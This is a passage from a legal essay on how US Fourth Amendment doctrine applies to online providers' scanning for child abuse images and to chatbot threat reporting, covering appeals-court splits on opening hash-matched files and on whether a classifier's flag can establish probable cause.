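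NCMEC's status also matters because it gives providers hashes. If it is part of the government, a government body helps choose what private companies look for. Rauch Sharak made this argument, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that supplying a list is too remote from the search to count as taking part in it. The court did not decide whether NCMEC is governmental.

That answer works well for Google, which builds its own list of hashes, but it is less convincing for a small company that relies entirely on NCMEC's list, since that list determines every match. If the police gave a landlord a list of stolen paintings and he checked every flat in his building against it, a court would at least want to know whether they had also asked or encouraged him to search.

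### If a law required scanning

If Congress repealed subsection (f) and required every large provider to compare its users' files with NCMEC's list, the providers would be acting under government orders, as the railroads were when they carried out the compulsory tests after accidents. The scan would be the government's, and if it was a search, the government would have to justify searching millions of people it did not suspect.

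American courts usually enforce the Fourth Amendment by excluding unlawfully obtained evidence, and often any further evidence it led the police to. Rosenschein wanted the court to exclude both the images he had uploaded and those found at his home, because the uploaded images had led the police to the others. If he had been right that Chatstep was the government's agent and that its scan was an unlawful search, he might have gone free. A law requiring companies to scan could therefore endanger the convictions that voluntary scanning now makes possible, even if it was meant to catch more offenders.

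The danger would take time to develop because, under *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), prosecutors can generally use evidence that officers gathered in reasonable reliance on a statute before a court struck it down. If a court struck down a scanning law, the first offenders caught under it would probably stay in prison, but prosecutors could not rely on *Krull* for evidence gathered after the ruling.

The government could argue that a scan that reports only contraband is not a search, an argument that is most plausible for exact hash-matching. It could also argue that users had no reasonable expectation of privacy. The court in *Rosenschein* accepted that argument as an alternative ground because the defendant had shared his images with strangers in a chatroom where any user could report them. That reasoning does not extend easily to a private email or a family's stored photographs.

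Otherwise the government would have to rely on the special-needs exception, which allows some searches and stops without individualised suspicion when they serve a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement. The alcohol and drug tests of railway workers in *Skinner* qualified. Regulators had linked alcohol or drugs to at least 21 significant train accidents between 1972 and 1983, in which 25 people died. They wanted the tests to prevent more accidents rather than to help prosecute workers.

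In *Michigan v. Sitz* (1990) the U.S. Supreme Court allowed police to stop every driver briefly at a roadside checkpoint and look for signs of drunkenness. In *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) the Court rejected checkpoints meant to find illegal drugs. Indianapolis had set up six roadblocks in 1998, where officers stopped a predetermined number of cars, checked each driver's licence and led a drug dog around each car. Officers could not choose which cars to stop, and a stop was to last no more than five minutes unless they found something suspicious.

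The roadblocks were also more productive than the checkpoint in *Sitz*, which had led to the arrest of fewer than 2% of drivers. Police stopped 1,161 vehicles and arrested 104 people, 55 of them for drug crimes. The Court still struck down the roadblocks because of their purpose. The *Sitz* checkpoint was meant to catch drunk drivers, who are an immediate danger to other people on the road, while the Indianapolis police were looking for evidence of ordinary crime. Justice O'Connor wrote that the Court could not approve stops justified only by the "ever-present possibility" that any given motorist had committed some crime.

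Edmond was about stopping cars, and the Court repeated that the dog's sniff was not a search. Scanning doesn't stop anyone, so the decision would matter only if a scan were a search. The decision would then be a serious obstacle, because scanning every account to find evidence of child abuse looks much like stopping every car to find drugs.

Supporters of a scanning law could reply that its main purpose is to protect children. A new photograph may lead police to a child who is still being abused, and removing an old one spares the person in it from having it shared further. Both aims are more urgent than finding marijuana in a car boot.

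The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar defence in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001). A public hospital in South Carolina had tested pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent and given positive results to the police. The hospital said it wanted to get the women into treatment and protect their babies. The Court accepted that this might be the ultimate goal, but held that the programme's immediate objective was to produce evidence for the police, who would use the threat of prosecution to push the women into treatment.

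A scanning law combined with section 2258A would have the same difficulty, because whatever the scan found would go to the police through NCMEC. Congress could strengthen the special-needs argument by requiring providers only to block listed images, without identifying the sender to anyone. Such a law would reduce the circulation of known material, but it would not produce leads to offenders and victims, which are the reason most supporters want scanning.

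### Lawsuits and liability bills

Lawmakers can also give companies a financial reason to scan. The STOP CSAM Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin reintroduced in 2025, would let victims sue providers that recklessly facilitate child sexual exploitation. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in June 2025, but it still needed to pass the full Senate and the House.

The bill does not order anyone to scan, but a company's lawyers might well advise that ignoring a cheap and widely used matching program would look reckless to a jury. If most providers then began to scan, a defendant could argue that the government had brought this about through the threat of liability, which was missing from Rauch Sharak's case. The prosecution would answer that a general threat of damages is much weaker than the control in *Skinner*, and that a company could reduce its risk in other ways,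 such as by handling complaints faster. The outcome would depend on how courts applied the new liability, because the law would more closely resemble an order if they consistently treated a failure to scan as reckless.

Two victims of child abuse, using the names Amy and Jessica, tried to hold Apple similarly liable under existing law. Their proposed class action accused the company of failing to stop the spread of abuse images on iCloud, its storage service. Apple had developed and then abandoned a matching system called NeuralHash, and the plaintiffs argued that the lack of any such system was a product defect. A federal judge in California, Noël Wise, dismissed the case in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026).

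Wise held that section 230 gave Apple complete immunity. The law stops plaintiffs from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post or share. To get around it, the plaintiffs cited an earlier case against Twitter, in which victims could sue over a faulty system for reporting abuse. Wise found that case different because a company can fix a reporting form without examining anyone's files, while Apple could find abuse images only by checking what users had stored. Apple had not broken the duty to report either, because it had not identified the images. An appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

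The judge was unhappy with the result. *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, by the law professor Goldman, quotes her description of the victims as "the collateral damage of our ineffective legal landscape". She wrote that if lawmakers wanted companies to deal with abuse images, they "must require it under the law", and that millions of people would lose some privacy as a result. Goldman objected that the judge had mentioned encryption only twice. He argued that making Apple scan private files would create an opening for attackers and for governments that want to control their citizens.

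Wise was right that victims have little recourse against a company that chooses not to scan. But if Congress followed her advice literally and required scans, it would remove the main reason courts have given for admitting the results, which is that companies scan by choice. Defendants would then have a stronger version of the argument that Rosenschein and Rauch Sharak lost. If Congress created liability instead, the strength of that argument would depend on how much choice the companies still had.

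### Conversations with chatbots

A conversation with a chatbot differs from a private message because the provider's own system is the other participant. The system has to process the text to answer it, so encryption between the user and the company does not prevent the company from accessing it. The conversations can also be very revealing. A man may tell a chatbot about a violent fantasy he has never mentioned to a friend or a doctor.

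OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, said in August 2025 that when a user appears to be planning to hurt others, its systems send the conversation to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to another person, the company may refer the case to the police. At that time it did not refer cases of self-harm, citing the privacy of the conversations.

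OpenAI set this threshold itself. Section 2258A covers the sexual exploitation of children and does not require a company to report a planned shooting. A separate federal statute permits, but does not require, communications providers to disclose messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury.

The rules came under scrutiny after an attack in Canada. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after automated tools and human investigators identified it as misusing the system to further violence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some had wanted to alert the Canadian police. The company decided not to because it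 saw no credible and imminent plan to cause serious physical harm. It contacted the police after the attack.

Critics argued that a company worried enough to ban a user should have told somebody. OpenAI answered that it also had to consider privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a young person and their family. If the company misreads a novelist's draft scene about a school shooting, a ban takes away the novelist's account, but a police report may bring armed officers to the door.

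However, police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental-health concerns and had once removed guns, which they later returned. Knowing this, they might have found the conversations more worrying than OpenAI's reviewers did, since the reviewers could see nothing else. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the killings.

Later that February, OpenAI told the Canadian government it had loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company treats the danger as serious enough to refer. OpenAI had discovered that the attacker had opened a second account, so it also promised better detection of banned users who return, along with a direct contact for the Canadian police. It said it would have referred the first account under the new rules.

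If an American court applied the state-agent test to these rules, OpenAI would probably count as a private party. It designed the scan, and it has its own obvious reasons not to help a killer. A law requiring it to report threats its staff had already identified would not necessarily change that, as long as the law left the scanning optional, as section 2258A does. The company would come closer to being a state agent if officials chose what its classifiers looked for or set the score at which a reviewer had to read a conversation. Governments have strong reasons to ask for both kinds of control after an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge.

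## Whether police need a warrant to open a flagged file

When a company scans by choice, the Fourth Amendment first matters when someone in government opens what the scan found. Google's report on Nico Lowers contained 156 files, 125 of which nobody at Google or NCMEC had opened. Detective Rider viewed at least three of those 125 without a warrant, and prosecutors argued that she had only repeated a search Google's software had already made. Federal appeals courts are split three to three on that argument.

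### Film boxes and a damaged parcel

The private search doctrine allows police to repeat a private party's search without a warrant, but not to go further than that party did. It grew out of *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), in which the Supreme Court let the government use papers that a private party had stolen, because the Fourth Amendment restrains only officials.

The Supreme Court applied that limit in *Walter v. United States* (1980). A company received boxes of obscene films meant for somebody else. Its employees read the explicit descriptions on the boxes, and one of them held a film up to the light but could not make out the pictures. The employees called the FBI, whose agents watched the films on a projector without a warrant.

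Five justices found a violation but could not agree on a reason (Raggi, 2024, *United States v. Maher*). Justices Stevens and Stewart thought the agents had exceeded the private search by watching what the employees had only read about. Justices White and Brennan would have required a warrant even if the employees had watched the films first, and Justice Marshall gave no reasons. The four dissenters accepted Stevens's rule but thought the boxes had already revealed what was on the films.

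Four years later, in *United States v. Jacobsen*, a majority adopted Stevens's rule. The Federal Express employees who found the white powder had put the bags back in their tube and the tube back in its box, so the drug agent had to unpack everything again. The Court held that he needed no warrant for this, because there was "a virtual certainty that nothing else of significance" was in the parcel. His chemical test went beyond the employees' search, but the Court allowed it because the test could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine. In a footnote, the Court added that police may not open a container just because a private party has told them it holds contraband.

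A hash match partly resembles both cases. Google's software has processed the whole file, much as the Federal Express employees unpacked the whole parcel. But nobody has seen the picture, just as the employees who read the film boxes had not watched the films.

### What users agree to

Prosecutors can also make the simpler argument that Lowers had no expectation of privacy in his files, because Google's privacy policy warned him that the company might analyse his content to detect illegal material. If so, Rider could open the files whether or not Google had viewed them.

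The trial judge accepted this argument, but the Fourth Circuit rejected it. The appeals court agreed that the policy reduced Lowers's expectation of privacy, but compared him to a hotel guest, who knows that the housekeeper has a key but does not expect the police to walk in. Telephone companies could listen for illegal calls in the 1960s, but Charles Katz still had a right to keep the FBI from listening to his. The government relied on a case in which a division of the CIA had warned its staff that it would audit their internet use. The court distinguished that case because the warning had come from the government itself.

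Much of this reasoning comes from *United States v. Warshak* (2010). In that case the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the government needed a warrant to make an internet provider hand over a customer's emails. The provider had reserved a right to access the emails, but the court held that the mere ability to access them did not end the customer's reasonable expectation of privacy. It left open whether broader terms of service could.

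Raggi left the same question open in *Maher*, which also involved Google. In its terms, Google wrote that it "may" review content, and in the next sentence it asked users not to assume that it did. Raggi also cited a 2018 Supreme Court decision about a man who broke a rental company's rules by driving its car without being listed on the rental agreement. The Court held that this did not by itself end his privacy against the police.

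One federal judge in Washington, D.C., took the opposite view in 2026, in a concurring opinion reproduced in FindLaw's *United States v. Johnson*. Google had told Stephen Johnson that it could monitor his account, remove child pornography and report it, so the judge thought he could not reasonably expect privacy in such files. The judge also relied on older decisions that allow the government to receive what a person has revealed to a third party. The Supreme Court has declined to extend those decisions to phone-location records, but the judge thought those records were different because a phone creates them automatically, while a user chooses to store abuse images.

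This last point is flawed because it depends on what the files turn out to contain. A user also chooses to store his medical records and his children's birthday pictures, and an officer cannot tell which kind of file she has until she opens it. Moreover, if accepting the terms ended a user's privacy, the Fourth Amendment would not protect his unflagged files either. Police could then search every email account with similar terms, unless a statute protected it.

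The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, is more receptive to the argument. In 2003 it held that a customer had no privacy in parcels of cash because Federal Express had warned customers that it might open parcels and told them not to send cash. The Fourth Circuit found that decision unpersuasive.

### Why Rider needed a warrant

The Fourth Circuit held that Rider had violated the Fourth Amendment, partly because the government had not proved that Google's hashing was reliable. The government had told the trial judge that it did not need a hearing, so no witness explained how the hashing worked. The judge still called the method "exceedingly reliable" because other courts had said so. American judges may take a fact as given if it is generally known or if an unquestionable source confirms it, but a finding from another case does not qualify. The trial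 judge had also faulted Lowers for failing to dispute the technology. The appeals court replied that the government had to prove it reliable, because the government wanted an exception to the warrant rule.

Better evidence would not have justified the search, because the court had two further objections. The first was that Google's reviewers had looked at someone else's files. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so Lowers could not have challenged a police search of a stranger's account. For the same reason, the court held, viewing the stranger's files could not remove Lowers's privacy in his own.

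Berzon (2021), in *United States v. Wilson*, illustrated this with a variation on *Walter*. If the misdirected films had reached a woman who had once seen another copy and recognised the box, she could have told the FBI with confidence what was on the reel, but the agents would still have needed a warrant to play it.

The second objection was that opening a file reveals more than a match does. In *Wilson*, Google's software had matched four email attachments and labelled them "A1", an industry code for a sex act involving a child who has not reached puberty. The agent who opened them could describe the people, their approximate ages and what they were doing, and he used those descriptions to get a warrant for the whole account. Berzon compared the A1 label to the film boxes in *Walter*, which gave more detail about their contents.

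The trial judge in *Lowers* had also compared the files to a car, which police may search without a warrant if they have probable cause. One reason for that rule is that a suspect can drive the car away. Lowers could not have moved or deleted the copies that Google had already sent to NCMEC, and those copies were more than seven months old before Rider opened any. Rider could have avoided the problem by instead opening some of the 31 files that Google's staff had viewed, since the private search doctrine covered those.

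The Fourth Circuit went too far in saying that a hash in isolation provides "no useful information", because Rider also knew that the codes matched those on a list of apparent abuse images. Raggi put the point better in *Maher*, writing that a match may well give the police strong probable cause for a warrant without showing them what is in the picture. She cited an earlier case in which the police needed a warrant to open a parcel even though the person who had packed and posted it had told them that it contained stolen property.

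### The Eleventh Circuit's answer

Richard Brillhart's case reached the Eleventh Circuit with better evidence about hashing. In May 2021 Google found four illegal files in three of his email accounts. Its staff had confirmed three by eye, and the software had matched the fourth. Katrina Lee, a police officer in Fort Myers, Florida, opened all four without a warrant. In uncontradicted testimony at a hearing, an investigator said that two files with the same hash are the same file, and a Google employee called the hash a digital fingerprint.

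In *United States v. Brillhart*, Newsom (2026) wrote for a unanimous court on 9 July that Lee had not needed a warrant to open the file. A Google employee had once looked at the picture and classed it as child pornography. When the computer found the same picture in Brillhart's account, another employee did not have to look at it to reach the same conclusion. Lee could therefore be virtually certain of what she would find, which was enough under *Jacobsen*.

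Newsom rejected the comparison with film boxes on technical grounds. A digital picture is a long series of 1s and 0s, and opening the file makes the computer display them as coloured dots on a screen. A hash function repeatedly breaks up and reshuffles the same 1s and 0s until a short code, the hash, remains. The hash follows automatically from the content, unlike the label on a film box, which somebody has to write and may get wrong. Newsom concluded that the hash "is the content" rather than a description of it.

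That conclusion goes too far. The hash in Brillhart's case seems to have been an MD5 code, which is 128 bits long whatever the size of the file, and Newsom notes that the process cannot be reversed for larger files. An officer who has only the code therefore cannot reconstruct the picture. But she can use it to match the file to one that somebody has already seen, much as a fingerprint can identify a known person. Newsom's argument is stronger if it relies only on the claim that this file is the same one the Google employee classified.

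Newsom also denied that the police had learned too much, because he thought the scope of a private search depends on which items the private party examined, not how closely. His court had previously allowed an agent to study a video more carefully than the people who found it, but not to watch a second video they had never played. He worried that if police could see only what a company had described in detail, a constitutional rule would depend on how well the company's staff investigated.

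He thought the other courts had asked the wrong question about the personal nature of Fourth Amendment rights. In his view, Brillhart could invoke his own rights, but he had no privacy left in this file once Google had searched it. The match connected the employee's earlier judgement to a file in Brillhart's account.

This answer works only if running the software counts as examining Brillhart's file, so that Lee was looking again at something Google had already examined. Otherwise, the only file anyone had examined before Lee opened Brillhart's belonged to a stranger. The best evidence for Newsom's view is that the software used every bit of the file, which distinguishes the scan from a tip about a sealed parcel. The best evidence against it is that nobody could have told Lee what the picture showed until she opened it.

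Supporters of scanning cannot easily combine Newsom's position with Posner's claim that a machine does not invade privacy because it is not a sentient being. It is odd to say that the software's check is too slight to invade anybody's privacy but still leaves the user with no privacy to lose. Newsom could reply that under *Jacobsen* the question is what the police learn, regardless of who or what looked first. He would then have to defend his view that the details of a picture do not matter once an officer knows its category.

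### The other courts

The Ninth Circuit (the western states) in *Wilson* and the Second Circuit (New York, Connecticut and Vermont) in *Maher* agree with *Lowers*. Two courts had reached the opposite result before *Brillhart* did. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas, compared opening a matched file to the chemical test in *Jacobsen*, because opening the file merely confirmed a suspicion.

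Berzon answered that the *Reddick* court had confused the two parts of *Jacobsen*. The Supreme Court had allowed the drug field test because it could only give a yes or no answer, not because it repeated the private search. But a person who opens a picture sees the faces, the room and anything else in the frame. Berzon thought opening a picture was closer to a full laboratory analysis of a drug, which her court had already refused to treat like a simple field test.

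In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit also declined to follow *Reddick*'s comparison. It held that the police needed no warrant because hash-matching was reliable enough to make them virtually certain of what they would see. But the court placed the burden of proof on the defendant, who never challenged the technology. *Miller* therefore supports the police less strongly when a defendant does challenge it.

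In federal prosecutions, whether police need a warrant to open an exact match that nobody at Google has viewed now depends on where they are. A detective in Charleston, South Carolina, needs one, but a detective in nearby Savannah, Georgia, does not. State and federal courts have also disagreed about the same search. A California appeals court upheld the search of Luke Wilson's four attachments before the Ninth Circuit ruled for him.

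Wisconsin's highest court sided with *Reddick* and *Miller* on 14 January 2026, in Michael Gasper's case. Snapchat's software had flagged a 16-second video in his account, and nobody at the company or NCMEC had watched it. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026), five of the seven justices held that the police did not exceed the scope of Snapchat's search by watching the video. They thought it irrelevant that the police might learn more from it than the software had.

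Justice Crawford disagreed, and Justice Dallet joined part of her opinion. Crawford compared the match to a reliable tip about a drug house, which does not allow officers to walk in and check. She also pointed out that the police had not repeated Snapchat's search, since they had not run any software.

On 14 April, Gasper asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review the decision, according to the docket in *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026). Wisconsin at first chose not to respond, but the Court asked it to, and then scheduled the petition for the justices' conference of 28 September.

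In *Brief in Opposition*, Wisconsin's lawyers (Kaul, Conway and Blimling, 2026) concede that courts disagree about the private search doctrine. They mainly object that the Supreme Court cannot take the case yet, because Gasper has not been convicted and still has other arguments to make in Wisconsin. They add that winning would not help him, since the prosecution could still use the ten illegal files police found on his phone. These are reasons to wait for a better case, but the courts will keep disagreeing until the Supreme Court takes one.

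### Exact matches and similar ones

*Brillhart* rests on evidence that a match means two files are identical, which is a fair description of MD5. An MD5 code has 32 characters, each with 16 possible values, so the number of possible codes is

16³² = 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

The chance that two unrelated files share a code by accident is negligible. In *Lowers*, the government's lawyer put it at 1 in 9.2 quintillion. The same figure appears in *Miller*, and came from a state agency's manual by way of an earlier case. The full figure is exactly 1 in 2⁶³, so it is not the figure for MD5, but it is small enough to support the same conclusion.

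But Google must use something other than MD5 at least some of the time. The affidavit in *Lowers* and its counterpart in *Maher* say that Google's system finds "very similar" images, which MD5, as a cryptographic hash, cannot do. The codes printed in the two decisions have 32 characters, like MD5 codes, but a company could match pictures by another method and list MD5 codes in its report to identify the files.

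Some of the reliability figures also come from other technologies. Newsom cites an error rate of one in fifty billion from Guy Rosenschein's case, but that case involved PhotoDNA, which is designed to recognise altered copies. The figure may be right for PhotoDNA, but it cannot show that two matching files are identical.

The difference was crucial in Johnson's case. In October 2020, Google sent 19 reports about files in his account, and none of its employees had watched the videos. Its video software can flag a file when any part of it matches part of a listed video, even if the copy is slightly modified or the clip is mixed with innocent footage. If ten seconds of a twenty-minute home video match, an officer who plays the file may see nearly twenty minutes of family life that no reviewer has watched. Nobody could be virtually certain that such a file contained nothing else of significance,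 so a warrantless viewing would be hard to justify even on Newsom's reasoning.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to decide whether police needed a warrant for Johnson's files. It said the earlier appeals cases had all involved exact matches and that it knew of no court that had accepted an inexact one. Neither statement is quite right, because the affidavits in *Maher* and *Lowers* did not rule out inexact matches, and the Wisconsin court had accepted a PhotoDNA match in Gasper's case a few months earlier. Kaul and colleagues explain that PhotoDNA compares the hashes of pieces of a file, so it can still identify a file after a small alteration.

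The evidence of PhotoDNA's accuracy in Gasper's case was modest. A detective testified that he had never received a PhotoDNA report without abuse material attached. That experience is useful evidence, but his statement does not show how many reports he had opened. The Wisconsin justices did not resolve whether reliability mattered. The Wisconsin State Public Defender notes that they suggested in one passage that it might not, and accepted in another that it could affect whether officers were virtually certain.

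### Why the evidence usually stays in

Defendants have gained little from winning this argument. Courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, so they admit it when exclusion would deter little. Lowers's conviction and eight-year sentence stood because the court found only a weak connection between Rider's search and the evidence at trial.

The Fourth Circuit considered that seven months had passed between the search and the discoveries in North Carolina. It also considered that Lowers had then agreed to two interviews, let officers search his phone and laptop, and told them where to find the flash drive, and that nothing suggested Rider had deliberately evaded the warrant requirement. Judge King agreed with the result but would have found no violation, for the reasons given in *Reddick* and *Miller*.

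The weak point in this reasoning is that every warrant application in the case described what Rider had seen. She had used those descriptions to get the warrant that brought officers to the parents' house, where the father mentioned his older son. The court said it did not condone the practice, but it stressed that the house had been a dead end and that the investigation would have stopped there if the parents had not agreed to talk.

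Ryan Maher lost for a different reason. When a New York investigator opened his file in July 2020, *Reddick* was the only appeals decision on the subject, and Raggi held that the investigator could reasonably have believed she needed no warrant. This good-faith exception will become harder to use in New York and the Carolinas, because rulings now require officers there to get a warrant.

Berzon and her colleagues, by contrast, set aside Wilson's federal conviction, because the trial judge had found that no exception would make the evidence admissible if the search was unlawful, and the government did not contest that finding on appeal.

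In Johnson's case the police did ask for a warrant, but only after Detective Thomas Sullivan had opened three or four of about 220 videos. A prosecutor then pointed out that the law was uncertain and told him to apply for permission to view them. Sullivan's application left out what he had seen. The magistrate judge agreed that there was probable cause but refused to sign the warrant because he thought it was unnecessary. The D.C. Circuit held that Sullivan could rely on that answer in good faith, and that the judge's decision gave him authority independent of his earlier viewing.

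### Flags that no person has checked

Even *Brillhart* assumes that a person looked at the picture at some point. Newsom wrote in a footnote that he did not need to decide whether a search with no human involvement could count as a private search. A classifier that flags a new photograph raises that question, because no reviewer has seen the photograph in anyone's account. The officer who receives the report knows only that a machine-learning model gave the photograph a high score.

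Such a score does not make an officer virtually certain of what a file contains. Even if 93 of every 100 photographs with a particular score were illegal, an officer who opened all 100 would see seven lawful ones, and checking a flagged conversation would expose even more lawful material. Under *Lowers*, an officer would need a warrant in both situations. The answer is less clear under the Wisconsin decision, because the majority focused on what the private company had searched, and a classifier processes the whole file.

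Police practice varies even for matches to known images. San Diego's child-exploitation task force used to open every image it received, but it changed its procedure after Wilson's case began and now obtains a warrant whenever the provider has not viewed the file. In Gasper's case, a state analyst and then a local detective each watched the video without a warrant. Lexipol, a company that trains police, tells officers in its explanation of the Gasper decision that a private search does not become a government search merely because an officer confirms what the private party found. That accurately describes Wisconsin law, but an officer in North Carolina who relied on it to open an unviewed match would repeat Rider's mistake.

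Companies could remove most of the difficulty by having an employee open every flagged file before reporting it. Justice Ziegler, who wrote the Wisconsin majority opinion, objected in a separate concurrence that requiring this could infringe victims' rights and cause needless further trauma. NCMEC cannot easily open the files instead, because a court may treat its analysts as part of the government.

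The concurring judge in Johnson's case feared that warrants would overwhelm investigators and judges, given that providers sent NCMEC 21.1 million reports in 2025. The concern is serious, but an officer does not need a separate warrant for every file. Sullivan's single application covered the videos in all 19 reports.

An officer who follows the *Lowers* rule has to persuade a judge without describing the picture. In *Wilson*, the court disregarded the agent's descriptions of the images and found the rest of his application inadequate because he had not explained how Google identified them.

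## Whether a machine's flag can amount to probable cause

An officer who has not opened a flagged file has little to put in a warrant application except the flag. The judge has to decide whether the flag creates probable cause. That depends on how often the software makes mistakes and on how rare illegal files are among those it checks, which no test of the software can establish. Scholars also dispute whether a statistical score, however accurate, gives a reason to suspect a particular person.

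### Informants, passengers and drug dogs

On 3 May 1978 the police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing Sue and Lance Gates of selling drugs. The writer predicted that Sue would drive to Florida and that Lance would fly down a few days later to drive the car back loaded with drugs. Officers confirmed that Lance had flown to West Palm Beach, spent one night in a motel room registered in his wife's name and driven north the next morning. A judge issued a warrant on that basis, and the police found marijuana in the car and the house.

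Before *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) reached the U.S. Supreme Court, the Illinois courts had excluded the evidence because an informant's letter failed a test that asked separately whether the informant was truthful and how he knew what he claimed. The Supreme Court replaced that test with a practical judgment based on everything in the application. A judge should decide whether there is a "fair probability" of finding evidence in a particular place, and strength on one point can make up for weakness on another.

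Both sides of the argument about software can cite the opinion. The Court said that if an informant is known for unusually reliable predictions, a judge may believe him even when he does not fully explain how he knows. The same reasoning could apply to a classifier with an excellent record, even though nobody can say exactly why it gave a picture a high score. But the Court also said that a judge's decision must not be "a mere ratification of the bare conclusions of others". It had earlier rejected an application in which officers swore only that a credible person had given them reliable information. An officer who writes only that a reputable company's software flagged a file tells the judge little more.

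The U.S. Supreme Court's *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) concerned suspicion of a person rather than a place. A Baltimore County officer stopped a car at 3:16 a.m. and found $763 in the glove compartment and five bags of cocaine behind the back-seat armrest. None of the three men in the car admitted owning the drugs, so he arrested them all. The Court held that probable cause cannot be expressed as a percentage and must relate to the particular person. It upheld the arrest of Pringle, the front-seat passenger, because three men in a small car with drugs and cash were probably in business together. It distinguished a 1979 case in which police with a warrant for a tavern and its bartender had also searched the customers.

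A family that shares a computer is more like the tavern than the car. A flag may give the police probable cause to search the account that held the file, but it does not show that everyone who uses the computer knew about the file. The police need more evidence to arrest one of them. They may need less to search the house, because a warrant for a place requires only that evidence is probably there.

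In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how the police can prove that a detector works. William Wheetley, a dog handler in Liberty County, had stopped Clayton Harris's truck over an expired number plate. Aldo, his German shepherd, alerted at the driver's door handle. Wheetley found none of the drugs that Aldo had learned to detect, but he did find 200 pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. Aldo alerted again on a later stop, but Wheetley found nothing of interest.

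Florida's highest court had ruled that the police must always produce records of a dog's performance in the field, including its false alerts. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected any fixed checklist. If a genuine organisation has tested a dog in controlled conditions and certified it, a judge may presume that its alert provides probable cause. The defendant can contest this by showing that the tests were too lax, by questioning the handler about the dog's record, or by pointing to a problem with the particular alert, such as cueing by the handler.

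### Testing software like a dog

Lawyers saw at the time that *Harris* might matter for other detectors. The privacy organisation EPIC submitted a brief in the case, and its page *Florida v. Harris* describes the issue as whether probable cause exists whenever police use a technique they assert reliably identifies contraband. A judge applying *Harris* to a scanner would want to know what examples its makers trained it on, who tested it, and how it performed on files outside its training data, and would want records of its mistakes. A defendant would need access to all of this to challenge the scanner's reliability.

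But the most useful evidence is different for software than for a dog. The Court preferred controlled tests to field records because a dog that alerts at an empty car may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. Pictures leave no such traces, and a reviewer who opens a flagged file can usually tell whether the flag was right, so a scanner's field record is better evidence than Aldo's was.

Controlled tests can mislead a judge about software that checks everyone. Suppose testers give a classifier 1,000 illegal pictures and 1,000 legal ones, and it flags 900 of the illegal pictures and one of the legal ones. In the test, 99.9% of its flags are right. But if only one in 10,000 of the pictures it checks in real use is illegal, most of its flags will be wrong at the same error rates.

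The Court also trusted police training programmes because the police have their own reasons to want accurate dogs. A false alert wastes officers' time and can put them at risk. A provider has weaker reasons to avoid false flags. It risks a fine if it knowingly withholds a report, while a mistaken report mostly burdens the police and the user.

Defendants may also find a scanner harder to challenge than a dog. Harris's lawyer could question Wheetley at a hearing because Wheetley had searched the truck without a warrant. When police apply for a warrant, the judge normally hears only from them, and *Gates* requires later courts to give the judge's decision great deference. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant who wants a hearing on whether the application was truthful must first make a substantial showing that the officer lied or recklessly disregarded the truth. A defendant can hardly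 make that showing if the company keeps the software secret.

In a statement in the *Maher* case, a Google manager described the company's hashing as proprietary. Raggi noted that the manager did not specify what reviewers must find before they classify an image as child pornography, or identify who had classified this one. If the application omits such information, neither the judge nor the defendant is likely to get it in time.

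### Why the rarity of illegal files matters

The share of flags that are right is called the positive predictive value. It equals

s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p)),

where p is the share of checked items that are illegal, s is the share of illegal items that the software catches, and f is the share of legal items that it wrongly flags. The top of the fraction represents the correct flags, and the bottom represents all the flags, correct and false.

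In an invented example, a provider checks 10 billion images, of which 1 million are illegal (p = 0.0001). The software correctly flags 90% of the illegal images, or 900,000. If it wrongly flags one legal image in a thousand (f = 0.001), it produces about 10 million false flags, and about 8% of its flags are right. If it wrongly flags one legal image in a million (f = 0.000001), it produces about 10,000 false flags, and about 99% of its flags are right.

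Both versions sound accurate. A company could truthfully advertise the worse version as clearing 99.9% of legal images, and an officer might repeat that figure in a warrant application. A judge could easily take it to mean that the flagged picture is 99.9% likely to be illegal, although the true probability in the example is 8%.

Suppose the police use the worse version on the account of a man whom a witness has seen trading abuse images, and that one image in a hundred is illegal in accounts that police search on such evidence. With p at 0.01, s at 0.9 and f at 0.001, about 90% of the flags are right. The software is no better than before, and a flag still multiplies the odds that an image is illegal by s divided by f, which here is 900. More of the flags are right because the witness's evidence had already raised the starting odds a hundredfold.

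Individualised suspicion therefore reduces how accurate the machine needs to be. A provider that checks everyone has no witness, so its software needs a much lower false-positive rate, f, to compensate. Exact hash-matching can plausibly achieve this. Measurement is needed to establish whether perceptual hashing and classifiers can too, and the published error figures, which relate to the next stage of the process, are much less complete than a judge would want.

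Courts often cite the error rate for a single comparison. In *Brillhart*, Newsom quoted a guide for judges that puts the chance of any two sets of data sharing a hash at less than one in a billion. But a scanner compares each file with every entry on its list. If the list had a million entries, a chance of one in a billion per comparison could give an f as high as 0.001, the rate at which 92% of the flags in the invented example are wrong. With MD5, accidental matches are too rare for the size of the list to matter. For other methods, a judge needs to know the error rate for checking a file against the whole list.

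### Counting people instead of pictures

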